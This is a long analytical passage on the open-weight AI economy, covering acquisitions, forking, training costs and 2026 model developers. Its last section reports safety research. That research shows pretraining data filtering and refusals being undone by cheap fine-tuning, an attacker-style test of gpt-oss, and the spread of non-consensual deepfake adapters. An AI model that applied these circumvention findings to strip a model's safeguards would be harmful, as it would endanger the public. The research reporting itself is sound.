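The purchase would also affect the evidence on concentration, because Nvidia would own the hub's download and family-tree data. Huang says Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and datasets to the hub. Independent studies that need the hub's internal records would depend on Nvidia to share them.

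### Developers of open models as takeover targets

Fernholz's *Open-Weight AI Companies Are the Valley’s Hottest Acquisition Targets*, from late August 2026, grouped the expected Hugging Face deal with Nvidia's agreement with Poolside. A Ukrainian version, Сизов's *Компанії з відкритим штучним інтелектом є найбажанішими цілями придбання в Долині* (2026), adds that the payment company Stripe had bought OpenRouter for over $7 billion. Au, in *Stripe buys OpenRouter, Nvidia buys Hugging Face*, puts the price at about $8 billion and notes that OpenRouter and Hugging Face are platforms, not model builders. Of the three deals, only the Poolside deal took staff from a company whose main business was training open models.

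The prices look high relative to current use of open-weight models. Сизов cites a survey of company spending in which only 6 percent of businesses use them, and another measure that puts use among software developers at 2 percent. Buyers are probably paying for expected growth. Nvidia also wants a share of model-building because OpenAI and Google now design their own chips. Its Nemotron models have not attracted much use, and the hub would give Nvidia access to a very large group of developers.

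Poolside had run short of money before Nvidia invested. 권 reports that at the end of 2025 it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a large cluster of processors. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Nvidia is now investing $1 billion, and Poolside plans to distribute the $6 billion licence fee to its investors by the end of 2027. It still has its founders and its software, but most of its engineers will leave.

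In October the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection AI, a start-up in which it has already invested $800 million, or to increase its stake. In *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, Constantin (2026) says an acqui-hire could give Nvidia the start-up's staff and technology without a lengthy review.

Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, which investors valued at $25 billion in April, excluding their new investment. Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October and compares it to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达加码布局开放AI模型，据悉正洽谈收购Reflection AI* (2026), Nvidia is reportedly in talks to acquire Reflection, which could give it the frontier model it lacks. The talks could fail, leaving Nvidia to invest more or to supply chips and computing power.

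Such a takeover would barely change concentration as measured by downloads. Suppose Nvidia had 3 percent of language-model downloads and Reflection 1 percent. The HHI would rise by 2 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0006, far too little to concern a competition authority. The larger effect would be on the future supply of base models. If Nvidia absorbed Reflection as well as Poolside's engineers, one company would make training decisions that three used to make separately.

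Researchers also leave without any deal between their employers. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, which makes Inkling, left in 2026 and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Meta also quickly lost several researchers it had recruited at great expense for its superintelligence group, some of them to OpenAI.

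These moves mostly take people to companies whose best models are closed. Money is part of the reason, but researchers also told Axios that they care about access to computing power, and the richest laboratories have the most. When researchers leave, the published weights remain available, but their former employer loses knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which training runs failed and why. Frequent departures can also interrupt the work of those who stay.

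### Whether a copy can replace the original project

People who are not worried about these deals point to the licences. Under a permissive licence such as MIT, anyone may copy a project's code and continue developing it, which is called forking. If OpenAI neglected uv or added something users disliked, others could fork the last good version.

Armin Ronacher, whose packaging tool Astral had merged into uv, wrote in 2024 that uv was "very forkable and maintainable" even in the worst possible future. Douglas Creager, an Astral engineer, made the same argument on the day of the announcement. Creager could not promise that OpenAI's motives would stay the same, but said the licence made "fork and move on" the worst outcome.

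Critics answer that a copy is useless without people to maintain it. One participant in the Python community's discussion of the deal counted the potential maintainers. GitHub lists 536 contributors to uv, but only 57 accounts had made at least five commits. Excluding two bots, Anthropic's Claude, and nine listed members of Astral leaves at most 45 people. Each would need to know both the programming language Rust and the details of Python packaging, and have several hours a week to spare.

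Another critic argued that if copying were a real alternative, OpenAI would have copied uv for free instead of buying the company. The purchase shows that OpenAI values the engineers more than the code, but not that nobody else could maintain uv, because OpenAI also wants those engineers to work on Codex, and copying uv would not have brought them in.

Defenders of forking can point to examples such as OpenTofu, a community copy of the infrastructure tool Terraform that is still being developed. Keeping a tool safe with security fixes also takes far fewer people than matching the original feature by feature. And 45 candidates is not hopelessly few compared with vLLM's 61 committers, though employers pay many of those committers.

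A copy's chances depend largely on whether some company would pay for it. The prospects look fairly good for llama.cpp, since AMD, Intel and other processor makers want local models to run well on their products. If Nvidia favoured its own chips, its rivals would have a motive to support a copy and the engineers to do it. Astral's tools have plenty of corporate users but no similarly obvious sponsor, unless Anthropic or another competitor of OpenAI funded a copy.

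A sudden change, such as a new licence or a hidden payment requirement, gives users a clearer moment to organise than gradual neglect does. If a buyer moves engineers to other work one at a time, releases slow down and faults go unfixed for longer, but there is no particular day when continuing with the original becomes worse than starting again. By the time users agree to leave, the outside contributors may have lost touch with the code.

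Open release makes it much easier for others to continue developing a tool than a model. Someone who copies llama.cpp has everything needed to write the next version, but a copy of a Poolside model's weights isn't enough to train its successor. Poolside published weights for anyone to use, while Nvidia paid $6 billion for access to the software used to build them.

### New companies and new money

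Maintainers also start companies. At Inferact, vLLM's creators keep working on their engine without being employed by a large technology company. Prime Intellect, which rents computing power to developers who run open models, reached a $1 billion valuation in July 2026. Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* reports that the company was then buying a start-up to speed up its service.

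Several Western companies also released open models within a single week around the start of October, according to *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026). Mozilla noted in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights, which fits Meta's release of Muse Glimmer.

Venture investors have been less enthusiastic. PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026) describes American start-ups racing to build alternatives to Chinese open-weight models despite little interest from these investors. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60 percent of the venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Reflection's valuation shows that a new open-weight developer can still raise large sums, though Nvidia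 is among its most important backers.

Acquisitions could either encourage or discourage new companies. Founders and investors who see Nvidia pay $6 billion for a licence may be more willing to start or fund a company like Poolside. Siegel Singh argues that licence-and-hire deals discourage new companies, because ordinary employees often miss out on the payment and investors may lose the very large returns that make up for their failed investments. The Poolside deal only partly supports this argument, because its investors are due to receive the whole licence fee, although employees without an offer from Nvidia benefit less.

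News coverage can't show which effect is stronger, because it covers only a small part of what happens. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) counts 5,700 acquisitions of AI and machine-learning companies between 2020 and 2025. Only 21 percent had a disclosed price, and in most of the other 4,500, larger companies absorbed small teams without publicity.

The count covers all of AI, so it doesn't show how many of those teams worked on open-weight models or the tools around them. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because journalists are more likely to report a $6 billion licensing deal than three engineers leaving a small library, though those three may have been its only engineers. Start-ups that close without a buyer are even easier to miss. The known deals show that large companies are absorbing maintainers and model builders, and how they do it. Measuring the net effect would require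 a yearly record of who employs the members of every team that trains open-weight models or maintains a major tool.

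## What training costs and compute show

Building a model is expensive and copying one costs almost nothing, as Nvidia's deal with Poolside illustrates. Economists expect a market with such costs to end up with a few large producers. Open-weight development only partly fits that expectation. The number of organisations training large models grew in 2026, but most of them need income from something other than the models they give away.

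### From high fixed costs to few producers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the costs of a general-purpose model into three types. Pre-training, the long first stage of training on a huge amount of text, is a large fixed cost that the developer pays once, however many people use the model. Fine-tuning adds a much smaller fixed cost for each field of use. Running the model adds a low variable cost for each request.

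Average cost = F/q + c

To break even, a developer must charge enough for its tokens to cover the cost of producing them and the fixed cost of training. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. A developer that sold 1.3 trillion tokens from such a model would need to recover $100 of training cost on every million. One that sold a hundred times as much would need to recover only $1. OpenAI charged about $10 per million tokens in late 2024, so the smaller seller could not have competed.

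Economies of scope add to the advantage because one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, which spreads its training cost across many industries.

Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing power for leading models had risen about 3.1-fold a year for 15 years. For example, if customers pay $10 billion a year beyond running costs and each developer must spend $1 billion a year to keep up, the market can support ten developers. If customers' payments then double every year while the cost of keeping up rises 3.1-fold, the market can support six developers after one year, four after two and two after three. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several.

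The leading laboratory can also use its better models to write the code for the next ones, and it can more easily hire skilled researchers, who prefer employers with plenty of computing power.

Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that demand may grow as fast as costs, which would weaken the argument. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of every rival. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4.

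### Market power when the product is free

Competition authorities worry about concentrated markets mainly because a few sellers can raise prices. A developer that releases weights under a permissive licence gives up that power over the released model, because any hosting company can offer it and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Korinek and Vipra add that free distribution is best for consumers, since one person's copy takes nothing away from anyone else's.

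Someone still has to pay the fixed cost of training. A host that spent nothing on training can undercut the developer that spent millions, so the developer needs another reason to train the next model. The developer also keeps influence that a price index would not measure, because it chooses the training data, languages, sizes and release date, and decides whether to make another version.

A restrictive licence can restore some of a developer's pricing power. Moonshot requires companies that host or fine-tune Kimi K3 for customers to sign a commercial agreement (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#23)*). Tencent, by contrast, moved its Hy3 model from a restrictive licence to Apache 2.0.

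### A cost ladder

Developers rarely publish training bills, but a standard approximation gives the amount of arithmetic:

Operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Only the parameters used for that token count. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network.

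Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any token. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, a news article on its release, reports that it was trained on 25 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took 6 × 12 billion × 25 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²⁴, operations. If a data-centre processor completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the training run would take 1.25 million processor-hours and cost $2.5 million.

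The table applies the same assumptions to cheaper kinds of work. The small model and the fine-tuning jobs are invented examples of ordinary size.

| Work | Example | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Gemini Ultra, 2023 (published estimate) | $130 million |
| Training a large open-weight model | Nemotron 3 Super | $2.5 million |
| Training a small model | 1 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | $83,000 |
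| Fine-tuning | 8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | $7 |
| Training an adapter | The same model and data | $4 |
| Quantizing | The same model, ten minutes on one processor | Under $1 |

These figures underestimate the true cost because they leave out salaries, data, failed runs and experiments, and because mixture-of-experts models use processors less efficiently than the formula assumes. Nemotron's real computing bill could easily be several times higher. But a higher rental price would raise all the calculated figures by the same proportion, so the ratios between them are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

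The largest cost gap is between training any model from scratch and fine-tuning one. Training the small model cost about 12,500 times as much as the fine-tune, while training Nemotron cost only 30 times as much as training the small model. Fifty fine-tuning attempts would cost less than a dinner for four in many cities.

Training an adapter reduces memory use more than it reduces cost. Ordinary fine-tuning stores about 12 bytes for each parameter, or 96 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model, because it keeps both the weights and a record of recent adjustments to them. Adapter training needs those records only for the small set of new weights. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 32 (a common setting for its size) has 1/64 as many weights. A current example is BTL-3, a rank-32 adapter that improves Qwen3.6-27B's coding (Raschka, 2026, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models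 This Week*).

Memory also explains why few people fine-tune the largest models. Arcee's Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The computation for the same fine-tuning job would cost only $11, which a hobbyist could afford. But storing 12 bytes per parameter takes 4.8 terabytes, the memory of 60 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and a hobbyist would struggle to set up that many.

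The ladder implies that companies and state-backed projects train large models, universities can manage smaller ones, and anyone can do the rest. The evidence fits the lower steps well. The AI Wire reports that Alibaba's Qwen team made only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on Hugging Face. The upper steps are less convincing, because a few million dollars of computing would not keep out many companies.

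### Who trained large models in 2026

At least 17 organisations published an original open-weight model with more than 100 billion parameters between January and November 2026.

| Country | Number | Developers, with one model each |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | Alibaba (Qwen3.5), Ant Group (Ling 2.5), DeepSeek (V4), Meituan (LongCat-2.0), MiniMax (M2.5), Moonshot (Kimi K3), StepFun (Step 3.5 Flash), Tencent (Hy3), Xiaomi (MiMo 2.5), Z.ai (GLM-5) |
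| United States | 4 | Arcee (Trinity Large), Nvidia (Nemotron 3), Poolside (Laguna S2.1), Thinking Machines (Inkling) |
| South Korea | 2 | Motif (Motif-3-Beta), Upstage (Solar Open 2) |
| France | 1 | Mistral (Large 4) |

The American entries start from Hugging Face's Summer report. Most Chinese entries come from release round-ups by Brand and Lambert and by Raschka (*A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026). Mistral joined the list late, when it published its trillion-parameter model on 29 October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). The list is a minimum because lesser-known developers are easy to miss.

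Chinese developers also make the largest models. In Hugging Face's monthly comparison of the largest models, the only American entries above 130 billion parameters are Nemotron 3 Ultra (561 billion) and Inkling (952 billion). The comparison must either be slightly wrong or date releases differently, because Raschka lists Trinity Large, an American model with 400 billion parameters, as released on 27 January.

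No single developer dominates, but developers are concentrated in a few countries, with an HHI by country of 0.42 when each developer is counted once. Ten Chinese companies subject to the same government are less independent of one another than ten companies in ten countries.

The group has grown, although the economic argument implied it would shrink. In August, Brand and Lambert found more companies training strong models, even though the total effort still costs each one hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. They wrote that they would have predicted consolidation by 2026 or 2027. In June, Brand and Lambert (2026) recalled in *Latest open artifacts (#22)* that a handful of mostly Chinese developers had dominated a year earlier.

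Matching an existing model costs less than being the first to reach its level. According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face's Fall report puts the leading open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores. A follower can read published methods, use free tools that others have tested, and train on a smaller cluster. SnipVote's *Mistral’s new 1T model aims to leapfrog closed and open rivals* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report, gives Mistral's cluster as 4,000 Nvidia processors. At $2 an hour each, they would cost $5.8 million a month.

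Demand has also grown quickly, which is the exception Korinek and Vipra allowed for, but consolidation could still come. They compare AI developers to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies lost money for years before a few came to dominate. They also suggest that rising costs helped cause the 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google took over much of the work of the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai. Poolside fits that pattern, and its place on next year's list is doubtful.

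### What Arcee's $20 million paid for

Arcee is the best-known evidence that a small company can still train a large model. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports the company's claim that its entire 2025 line-up, including Trinity Large, cost about $20 million. That figure covers salaries, computing, data, infrastructure and operations, whereas the usual estimates cover only a final training run.

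Arcee's budget is also plausible. The company had $30 million when it decided to train its own models, and it spent 65 to 70 percent of its capital, or $19.5–21 million, on the effort. If Arcee used as many training tokens as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Super, the ladder's assumptions put Trinity Large's final run at about $2.7 million. Even at three times that cost, more than half the budget would remain for staff, data and the smaller models.

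The $20 million leaves out what Arcee learned before 2025, when its business was adapting other developers' models, and the work it used for free, such as published research and open-source training software. It is also a poor guide to the cost of staying competitive. Arcee has since raised at least $150 million, according to a source who spoke to Fortune. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, says it is trying to catch up with GLM Flash, one of Z.ai's models.

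A team that already knew how to train a 400-billion-parameter model could enter the field with one for $20 million. McQuade said he "bet the company" on it. A failed run could have ended Arcee, while a large company could pay for several attempts.

### Public money

Governments can pay the fixed cost of training a model and give it away, so they don't have to recover the cost from customers. A Swiss public consortium trained the model Apertus on public supercomputers. Mozilla notes that the consortium released the weights, the data and the training code, which very few companies do.

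Apertus has 70 billion parameters, so it isn't on the list above, but parameter count is a poor guide to training cost. Apertus uses all 70 billion for every token, over five times as many as Trinity Large uses. Version 1.5 continued the training with 2 trillion more tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10²³ operations and costs about $1.2 million by the same arithmetic as the ladder. That is nearly half the estimate for Nemotron 3 Super, though the additional training used less than a tenth as much text. Mixtures of experts are a large part of why companies as small as Arcee can train models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

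Other fully open models come from similar institutions. *Latest open artifacts (#17)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes K2-V2, also with 70 billion parameters, from a project at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. Publicly funded and non-profit developers therefore contribute more to outside scrutiny than their share of downloads suggests. But they depend on grants and supercomputer time, and a new government or a rival research project could take either away.

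### Why producers give models away

Most producers earn money from something that a free model helps them sell. Meta earned its income from advertising, so giving Llama away cost it little. Korinek and Vipra add that the first Llama was clearly behind the best models of early 2023, so it could matter only if it was released for free. The same reasoning applies to any latecomer, which helps explain why so many new developers choose open weights.

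Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, which Brand and Lambert say brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Inkling gives Tinker's customers a model to fine-tune. Mistral instead used a period of exclusivity, offering Large 4 only through its own API for the first three weeks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*).

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. With that share, Nvidia gains from almost any growth in AI use outside the companies that design their own chips. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists the intended users of Nemotron as companies that host their own models, regulated industries, national AI programmes and developers who build on open weights. Nearly all of them need hardware. Nvidia also publishes Nemotron's training data and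 recipes, and developers who follow a recipe have a reason to buy the processors it calls for.

AMD, by contrast, needs to convince customers that its chips can replace Nvidia's. Its small Instella-MoE model, with 16 billion parameters, serves as a demonstration. AMD trained it on its own processors and released the intermediate versions from each stage. AMD and Nvidia each published at least 200 repositories in 2026, but many are only adaptations of existing models.

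This makes Nvidia important both as a producer of models and as the supplier of chips to the other producers. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, has shown that a large developer can train a model without Nvidia's chips. It trained LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. Brand and Lambert call it the first serious model from outside Huawei to be trained only on Chinese processors.

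### If a few producers stopped

Developers can stop releasing weights whenever their interests change, and some already hold back their best models. Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Max closed on the day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, according to AI Beat's *Open Weights at One Trillion*.

If AMD stopped releasing models, users would lose many convenient conversions, which others could redo cheaply, but no original model above 100 billion parameters. Losing Nvidia would matter more, because Nemotron is one of only four American model families of that size and comes with its training data. Poolside's engineers are also moving to Nvidia, so a single decision by Nvidia could leave the United States with two producers from the list.

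Alibaba's withdrawal would affect the most people, because more than two thirds of new language-model derivatives are built on Qwen. Few other Chinese developers could replace its small models, since Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters. But small models are the cheapest to replace. Training costs $83,000 in computing for a billion parameters, so Google, Tencent or a well-funded university could fill the gap within months, though matching Qwen's quality would also take good data and experienced staff.

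The large models would be harder to replace. Mozilla estimates that the best open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after the best closed ones, and that the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The closed models can therefore currently manage tasks about 1.7 times as long. If every developer stopped releasing large models for a year, the gap would be 16.4 months, and closed models could manage tasks about eight times as long:

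2^(16.4 / 5.5) = 7.9

Existing weights would still work, and people would continue to fine-tune them, but the models would fall further out of date. A freeze would limit both the good and the harm someone could do with a downloaded model, and it would leave independent safety researchers studying systems well behind the ones in commercial use.

### Training a model and running one

A cheap training run can produce a model that is expensive to use. A mixture-of-experts model computes with only a fraction of its parameters at a time, but the machine running it has to keep all of them in memory. At 4 bits per parameter, Poolside's Laguna S2.1, with 118 billion parameters, takes about 59 gigabytes and fits on Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer. Kimi K3, with about 2.8 trillion parameters, takes 1.4 terabytes.

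Kimi K3 therefore needs at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 an hour each, they cost $36 an hour, or about $315,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses the model. Eight such clusters cost as much in a year as training Nemotron 3 Super did, by the ladder's estimate.

Paying a host is usually cheaper than running a model in-house. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026). At that price, $315,000 buys 31.5 billion tokens, or 86 million a day for a year, far more than most organisations need. A host can spread the cost of its machines over thousands of customers, so running large models also has economies of scale.

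Future designs may widen the gap between a model's size and the compute needed to run it. Willison (2026) describes how Z.ai's GLM-5.4 passes text through some of the same layers several times, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters, though each pass still takes computing time. Estimates based on parameter count alone would then be too low for both training and running the model, and a law with a threshold for training compute would have to count the repeated passes.

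Small models account for most downloads and avoid most of these costs. A model with one billion parameters takes up half a gigabyte when stored at 4 bits per parameter, so it can run on a phone without a hosting provider.

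## What experiments and hub studies show about preventing misuse

A few organisations make the base models that thousands of people adapt, so governments could try to limit misuse by influencing those organisations before they release a model.

Developers have the most control just before release. They can still test the model, remove material from the training data and retrain, or keep the weights private. After release, they lose these options and any control over how people use the model. Tse and colleagues add that a company serving a closed model can label its output as AI-generated, while anyone running an open-weight model can leave the label out. They therefore advise developers who plan to publish weights to act on earlier signs of danger than they would for a closed model.

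### One careless developer is enough

Suppose that k developers can each build a model capable of helping with serious harm. Each one releases such a model without adequate safeguards with probability p, and they decide independently. The chance that one developer avoids this mistake is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)ᵏ. The rest is the chance that at least one fails:

Chance of at least one unsafe release = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

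| Capable developers | If p is 10% | If p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 15 | 79% | 14% |

Nobody has measured p, so the table shows how the risk grows with the number of developers but gives little indication of how high it is now. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one that works, so the risk depends most on the least careful developer.

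Concentration helps in this calculation. With p at 10 percent, going from 15 developers to 3 cuts the chance of an unsafe release from 79 to 27 percent. But keeping all 15 and making each more careful, so that p falls to 1 percent, cuts it to 14 percent. Developers also release new models repeatedly. If p is 10 percent for each release, three developers with four releases each have a 72 percent chance of at least one unsafe release.

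The assumption that developers decide independently is wrong, because they copy one another's methods and those in the same country answer to the same government. If all of them followed one rule, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of an unsafe release would stay at 10 percent however many there were. Ten of the 17 developers of large models in 2026 are Chinese. If those ten made a single joint decision and the other seven decided separately, there would be eight decisions and a 57 percent chance of an unsafe release, compared with 83 percent if all 17 decided separately.

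Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose fourteen developers each have a 1 percent chance of making an unsafe release and one has a 30 percent chance. The average is only 3 percent, but the chance of at least one unsafe release is 39 percent. Even if the fourteen careful developers never made an unsafe release, the chance would still be 30 percent.

Users can also move quickly to a less careful developer, as they did when most new derivatives switched from Llama to Qwen. People who alter models to refuse less have moved just as fast. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces these altered models on Hugging Face and finds that the share of new uploads built on Chinese base models rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. 10a Labs thinks the people altering models chose Qwen because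 it was widely available, not because they preferred Chinese models. A safety agreement that covered only the current market leader could therefore lose much of its effect within a year or two.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer who wants a lasting safeguard has to limit what the model learns, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. Only the organisation that trains the base model can do this, so data filtering is the best test of whether influencing a few developers would work.

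In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some models learned from all the text. For others, the team first removed biology documents that might help someone build a biological weapon. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in the milder version a small classifier then restored some of the harmless ones from the later part of the training data. The strictest filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training set. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

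The researchers then tested the models on public biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge but are not dangerous. On the version whose answers are hardest to guess, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not harm their general knowledge.

The team also simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly broke the added safeguards. Most people who modify a model start from the original release, so their versions would automatically lack the knowledge too.

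But 10,000 steps is not very expensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would now cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part. The public biology dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests and companion datasets, and real weapons knowledge would be harder to collect.

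Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that users supply. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding a second safeguard after training fixed this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could read it themselves, so the model may add little.

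Maiwald and colleagues tested the same idea on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as other models learn patterns in text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering worked better in larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on one test with viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on the same test with other proteins.

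Fine-tuning on the proteins filtered out of the training data restored the lost ability for about $80 at most. The cost was at least thirty times higher for the largest model than for one with 150 million parameters, so filtering might be harder to undo in much bigger models. Even so, the study weakens the case for relying on filtering in biology, where developers often publish specialised models far smaller than the leading language models.

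Removing individual tokens from training data works better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model knew as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents.

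Those factors measure what a model fails to learn, and the protection against attackers was much smaller. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much, whereas *Deep Ignorance* found a more than tenfold advantage. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and rival methods, so the tenfold figure may not hold in other settings.

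In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went a step further and trained models to be worse at the unwanted subject while they were learning everything else. With a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, an attack that costs about $50 today would cost about $1,000. That would discourage casual users, but a determined group could easily pay it. The method also reduces general ability somewhat, though this trade-off improves as models grow.

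Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering a whole field of science out of the training data builds a more durable safeguard, but filtering out toxic language or a very narrow topic does not. Whether filtering could work for hacking is unknown, because defending computer systems takes much of the same knowledge as attacking them.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a developer has filtered its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering in 2025 but didn't say precisely what they had removed or how well it worked. Hardly any prominent open-weight releases include their training data, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer's account or try fine-tuning the model to test it.

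### Testing a model as an attacker would

Before publishing a model, a developer can test what an attacker might turn it into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company investigated before releasing gpt-oss. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the level that OpenAI's safety rules call "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, "High" means giving novices real help in creating a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

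In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what a skilled group could do with the larger gpt-oss model if it had millions of dollars of computing but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch. Playing that group, they used OpenAI's own training tools to remove the model's refusals and make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

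The model improved considerably in biology, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. Training it for hacking made little difference, and no version could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints.

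OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below "High" in both areas and released it. The same work also tested filtering, with disappointing results. OpenAI had roughly halved the data in several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model without that reduction. This is weak evidence against removing a subject entirely, because a model may still learn from half of a very large collection most of what it would learn from the whole.

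Tests like these can give stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because another group might have better data or a training method invented after the tests. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the risk because their datasets were small and their tools were simple. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for the same kind of test but concludes that researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

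The approach is also harder for small developers than for large ones. Matching the imagined attacker's budget would cost at least $1 million per model, while Arcee spent about $20 million on its entire 2025 line-up. Most companies also have worse training tools than OpenAI, so they would be testing against a weaker attacker than their model may face.

Tse and colleagues also recommend worst-case testing. One of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, is a leading developer of open-weight models, which makes the advice more likely to reach the people who need it. However, the guidelines are voluntary.

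### Who makes the altered models

Studies of model hubs show how misuse has spread when developers did little to prevent it. The clearest case involves deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub for image generators. By the end of 2024, users had downloaded these 34,439 models 14.9 million times.

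The three researchers then examined over 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face more closely. About 96 percent depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that the people depicted had agreed to it. Some of these people were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The closer study covered derivatives of two image generator families, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux. Deepfake uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, 44 percent of the Flux adapters in the study's Civitai sample were deepfake models.

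A single release by one company, Black Forest Labs, quickly increased the supply of harmful deepfake adapters, which supports acting before release. But it's unclear what the company could have done. These adapters teach the base model a person's face from a small set of photographs, so removing pictures of that person from the original training data would not have prevented them.

Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads were spread unevenly across 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 models, nearly 3 percent of the total, and 1,397 had uploaded just one each. The other half of the accounts supplied 96 percent of the models. Banning the largest uploader would have had little effect on supply, but banning the roughly 1,400 repeat uploaders would have removed nearly everything, at least until they opened new accounts.

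Enforcement seems to make some difference. Hugging Face, whose rules forbid publishing depictions of people without their consent, hosted 197 of the deepfake models in the closer study, while Civitai hosted 1,884. The comparison is rough because the Civitai sample included only adapters, the form most deepfake models take. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site made to produce photorealistic images of children. These findings cover only openly shared models, and private groups may exchange others.

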